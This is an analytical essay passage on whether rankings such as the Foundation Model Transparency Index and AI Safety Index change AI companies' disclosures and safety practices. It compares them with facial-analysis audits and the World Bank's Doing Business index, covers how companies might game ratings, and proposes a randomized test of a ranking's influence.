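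Rankings can also affect companies indirectly, by influencing laws. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that policymakers drew on the index's first edition for the transparency requirements in the EU's AI Act and for a bill in the US Congress. If a ranking helps produce a law that makes every company disclose more, a comparison of ranked and unranked companies could miss the ranking's largest effect.

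### A ranking that got companies to disclose more

The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives better evidence of direct influence, because companies wrote documents specially for it. Researchers at Stanford and other universities use it to score AI companies out of 100 on what they disclose about topics such as training data, computing power and risk tests.

| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score |
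|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40.7 | 95 |

For the first edition, the researchers collected information that was already public. For the second, they asked companies to submit reports, and fourteen did. Companies published new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators, and some set up internal processes to do it. All eight companies scored in both editions improved, by an average of 19 points, although OpenAI gained only one.

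Companies would hardly have made these disclosures in that form without the ranking, which makes them stronger evidence than anything from the AI Safety Index. But some revealed little. Several companies, for example, earned points by clarifying that they had not used human labour to create training data. Disclosure is also easier to change than conduct, since a company can reveal how much computing power it used without using any less.

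The gains did not last. Between 2024 and 2025, Mistral's score fell by 37 points, Meta's by 29, OpenAI's by 14, Google's by 6, Anthropic's by 5 and Amazon's by 2. The scores fell partly because the researchers had rewritten the indicators. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that they made several of them harder to satisfy so that disclosures would provide useful information. The 2025 edition also added companies such as xAI and Midjourney, which scored 14 each.

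Some companies became less open. AI21 Labs had disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its 2024 model but did not do so in 2025. Anthropic and Mistral submitted reports for the 2024 edition but did not prepare them for 2025, so the researchers had to gather the information themselves. Companies that write their own reports and discuss them with the researchers score considerably higher, so a falling score can also mean that a company has stopped doing this.

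In 2025, the five members of the Frontier Model Forum in the ranking (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but have little to gain from a very high one. IBM, which scored 95, and the two companies just below it sell mainly to other businesses. Their customers may value openness more than ordinary chatbot users do. If so, a ranking has more influence on companies whose customers care about what it measures.

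### Companies that somebody had named

An audit of facial-analysis software allows a rough comparison with companies that escaped criticism. In *Gender Shades*, published in 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested how well three companies' products could tell a person's gender from a photograph. The products made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji repeated the test that August, using the same 1,270 photographs of politicians, and added two companies that the first audit had left out. Their results, published in 2019 as *Actionable Auditing*, include these error rates for darker-skinned women:

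| Company | In the first audit? | First audit | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | No | – | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | – | 22.5% |

All three named companies improved a lot, and by August each was doing better than Amazon and Kairos, which the audit had not named. Raji and Buolamwini had no earlier results for Amazon and Kairos, so those two might also have been improving from a worse start. The named companies might have tuned their products to photographs like the ones in the test. Still, the gap is so large that the audit probably had an effect.

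The audit had advantages that a ranking of safety plans lacks. It measured one specific fault in a product, anyone with the photographs could repeat the test, and engineers could fix the fault without giving up a product or delaying its release. If an AI company is told that it has no credible strategy for controlling superintelligence, it cannot fix that with better training data.

Aaron Chatterji and Michael Toffel's *How Firms Respond to Being Rated* (2010) found a similar pattern in a much larger sample, using environmental ratings that the agency KLD issued for investors. Companies with poor ratings might have improved anyway, because an unusually bad year tends to be followed by a better one or because they were already working on the problem. To address this, the study used KLD's decision to start rating many more companies, which gave several hundred firms to compare. Firms that received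 poor ratings later reduced their toxic emissions more than other firms did. The effect was stronger where improvement was cheap and in highly regulated industries, where a bad reputation could do more harm.

This fits the little that happened after the AI Safety Index, when Anthropic published a whistleblowing policy, which takes little effort, but no company produced a plan for controlling superhuman AI, which might take years of research. It also suggests that rankings will work better as regulation tightens, because a poor grade could then draw attention from regulators as well as journalists.

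### Writing for the rater

A company can raise its score by improving its safety practices or just by rewriting its safety plan. SaferAI's 65 criteria are public, so a company could add a sentence to its plan for each one it had missed. If all the criteria counted equally, raising ten of them from 10% to 50% would add about 6 points to its total. That would have taken Google DeepMind from 20% to 26% in the 2025 study, past both Meta and G42, even if its practices had stayed the same.

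Adding those sentences is not always gaming, because employees can hold the company to a written commitment, and so can the Attorney General if California's law covers it. It is gaming when the company does not intend to follow the text, or when it chooses promises it was going to keep anyway, such as promising four tests a year when it already runs six.

Raters can make this worse by punishing broken promises too harshly. Suppose a firm promise earns 5 points and a vague one earns 2. The company thinks there is a 20% chance that it will have to break the firm promise and be caught. If the rater deducts 10 points for a breach, the firm promise is still worth 3 points on average, more than the vague one. If the rater deducts 20, the firm promise is worth only 1, so the company will write "may" instead of "will". A rater could avoid this by giving vague promises no points. The firm promise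 would then be the better choice as long as the deduction was less than 25 points.

No one has shown that an AI company rewrote its framework to raise its rank. Google DeepMind and xAI replaced firm wording with "may", but SaferAI's method gives less credit for the weaker wording. The companies were more likely trying to protect themselves from legal or public criticism than to raise their scores.

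The World Bank's *Doing Business* index mattered enough to governments to be worth gaming. From 2003, it compared countries' business regulations on measures such as how many days it took to register a company. In 2012, when Russia ranked 120th, President Vladimir Putin ordered his government to reach 20th place by 2018. Russia had climbed to 28th by the 2020 edition.

The index mostly measured what the rules required of a standard, imaginary company. *How Business Is Done in the Developing World* (Mary Hallward-Driemeier and Lant Pritchett, 2015) compared it with surveys of real companies. The official times were a poor guide to how long companies waited for things like construction permits, because many of them negotiated their way around the rules. A government could therefore rise in the ranking by changing a law that few people followed. A ranking of safety frameworks has the same weakness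 if companies do not follow their frameworks.

WilmerHale, a law firm the World Bank hired to investigate its Doing Business index, reported in 2021 that the Bank's own staff had changed China's data for the 2018 edition under pressure from senior leaders. The changes kept China at 78th instead of letting it drop to 85th. At the time, the Bank was seeking support for a capital increase, and China was an important shareholder. The Bank ended the index in September 2021.

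Nothing similar is publicly known about the AI rankings, but some raters also want cooperation from the companies they rate or have worked with them. The Future of Life Institute wants companies to answer its survey, and SaferAI helped write G42's framework. Both organisations publish the evidence behind each score, which makes it easier for outsiders to spot favouritism.

### A test that would separate the causes

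The Future of Life Institute could find out how much its advice matters by withholding some of it at random. For each of nine companies, it would list twenty specific practices the company had not adopted, such as publishing a whistleblowing policy or letting outside testers publish without approval. It would randomly choose ten to recommend in the next edition and give a sealed list of the other ten to a third party. A year later, people who did not know which practices the institute had recommended would count how many from each group the company had adopted.

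A new law or a change of chief executive would affect both groups of practices about equally, so any large difference between them would probably come from the Index. With 90 practices in each group, the test would have a more than 80% chance of detecting a rise in adoption from 15% to 35%, if adoption decisions were roughly independent. The estimated effect would be too low if a company embarrassed about one practice also fixed others that nobody had mentioned. It would be too high if the company dropped a practice on the sealed list to make room for a recommended one.

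The institute could make the scores themselves comparable by asking its current reviewers to regrade some of the July 2025 evidence alongside the new evidence. If they gave the old evidence lower grades than the first panel did, the difference would show how far standards had risen, and the institute could correct the trend for it.

Neither exercise would show whether a company follows the practices it adopts. To find out, the institute would need help from people with inside access to the companies, such as METR's staff at Anthropic. They could check, for example, whether anyone has used a new whistleblowing channel and what happened to the report.
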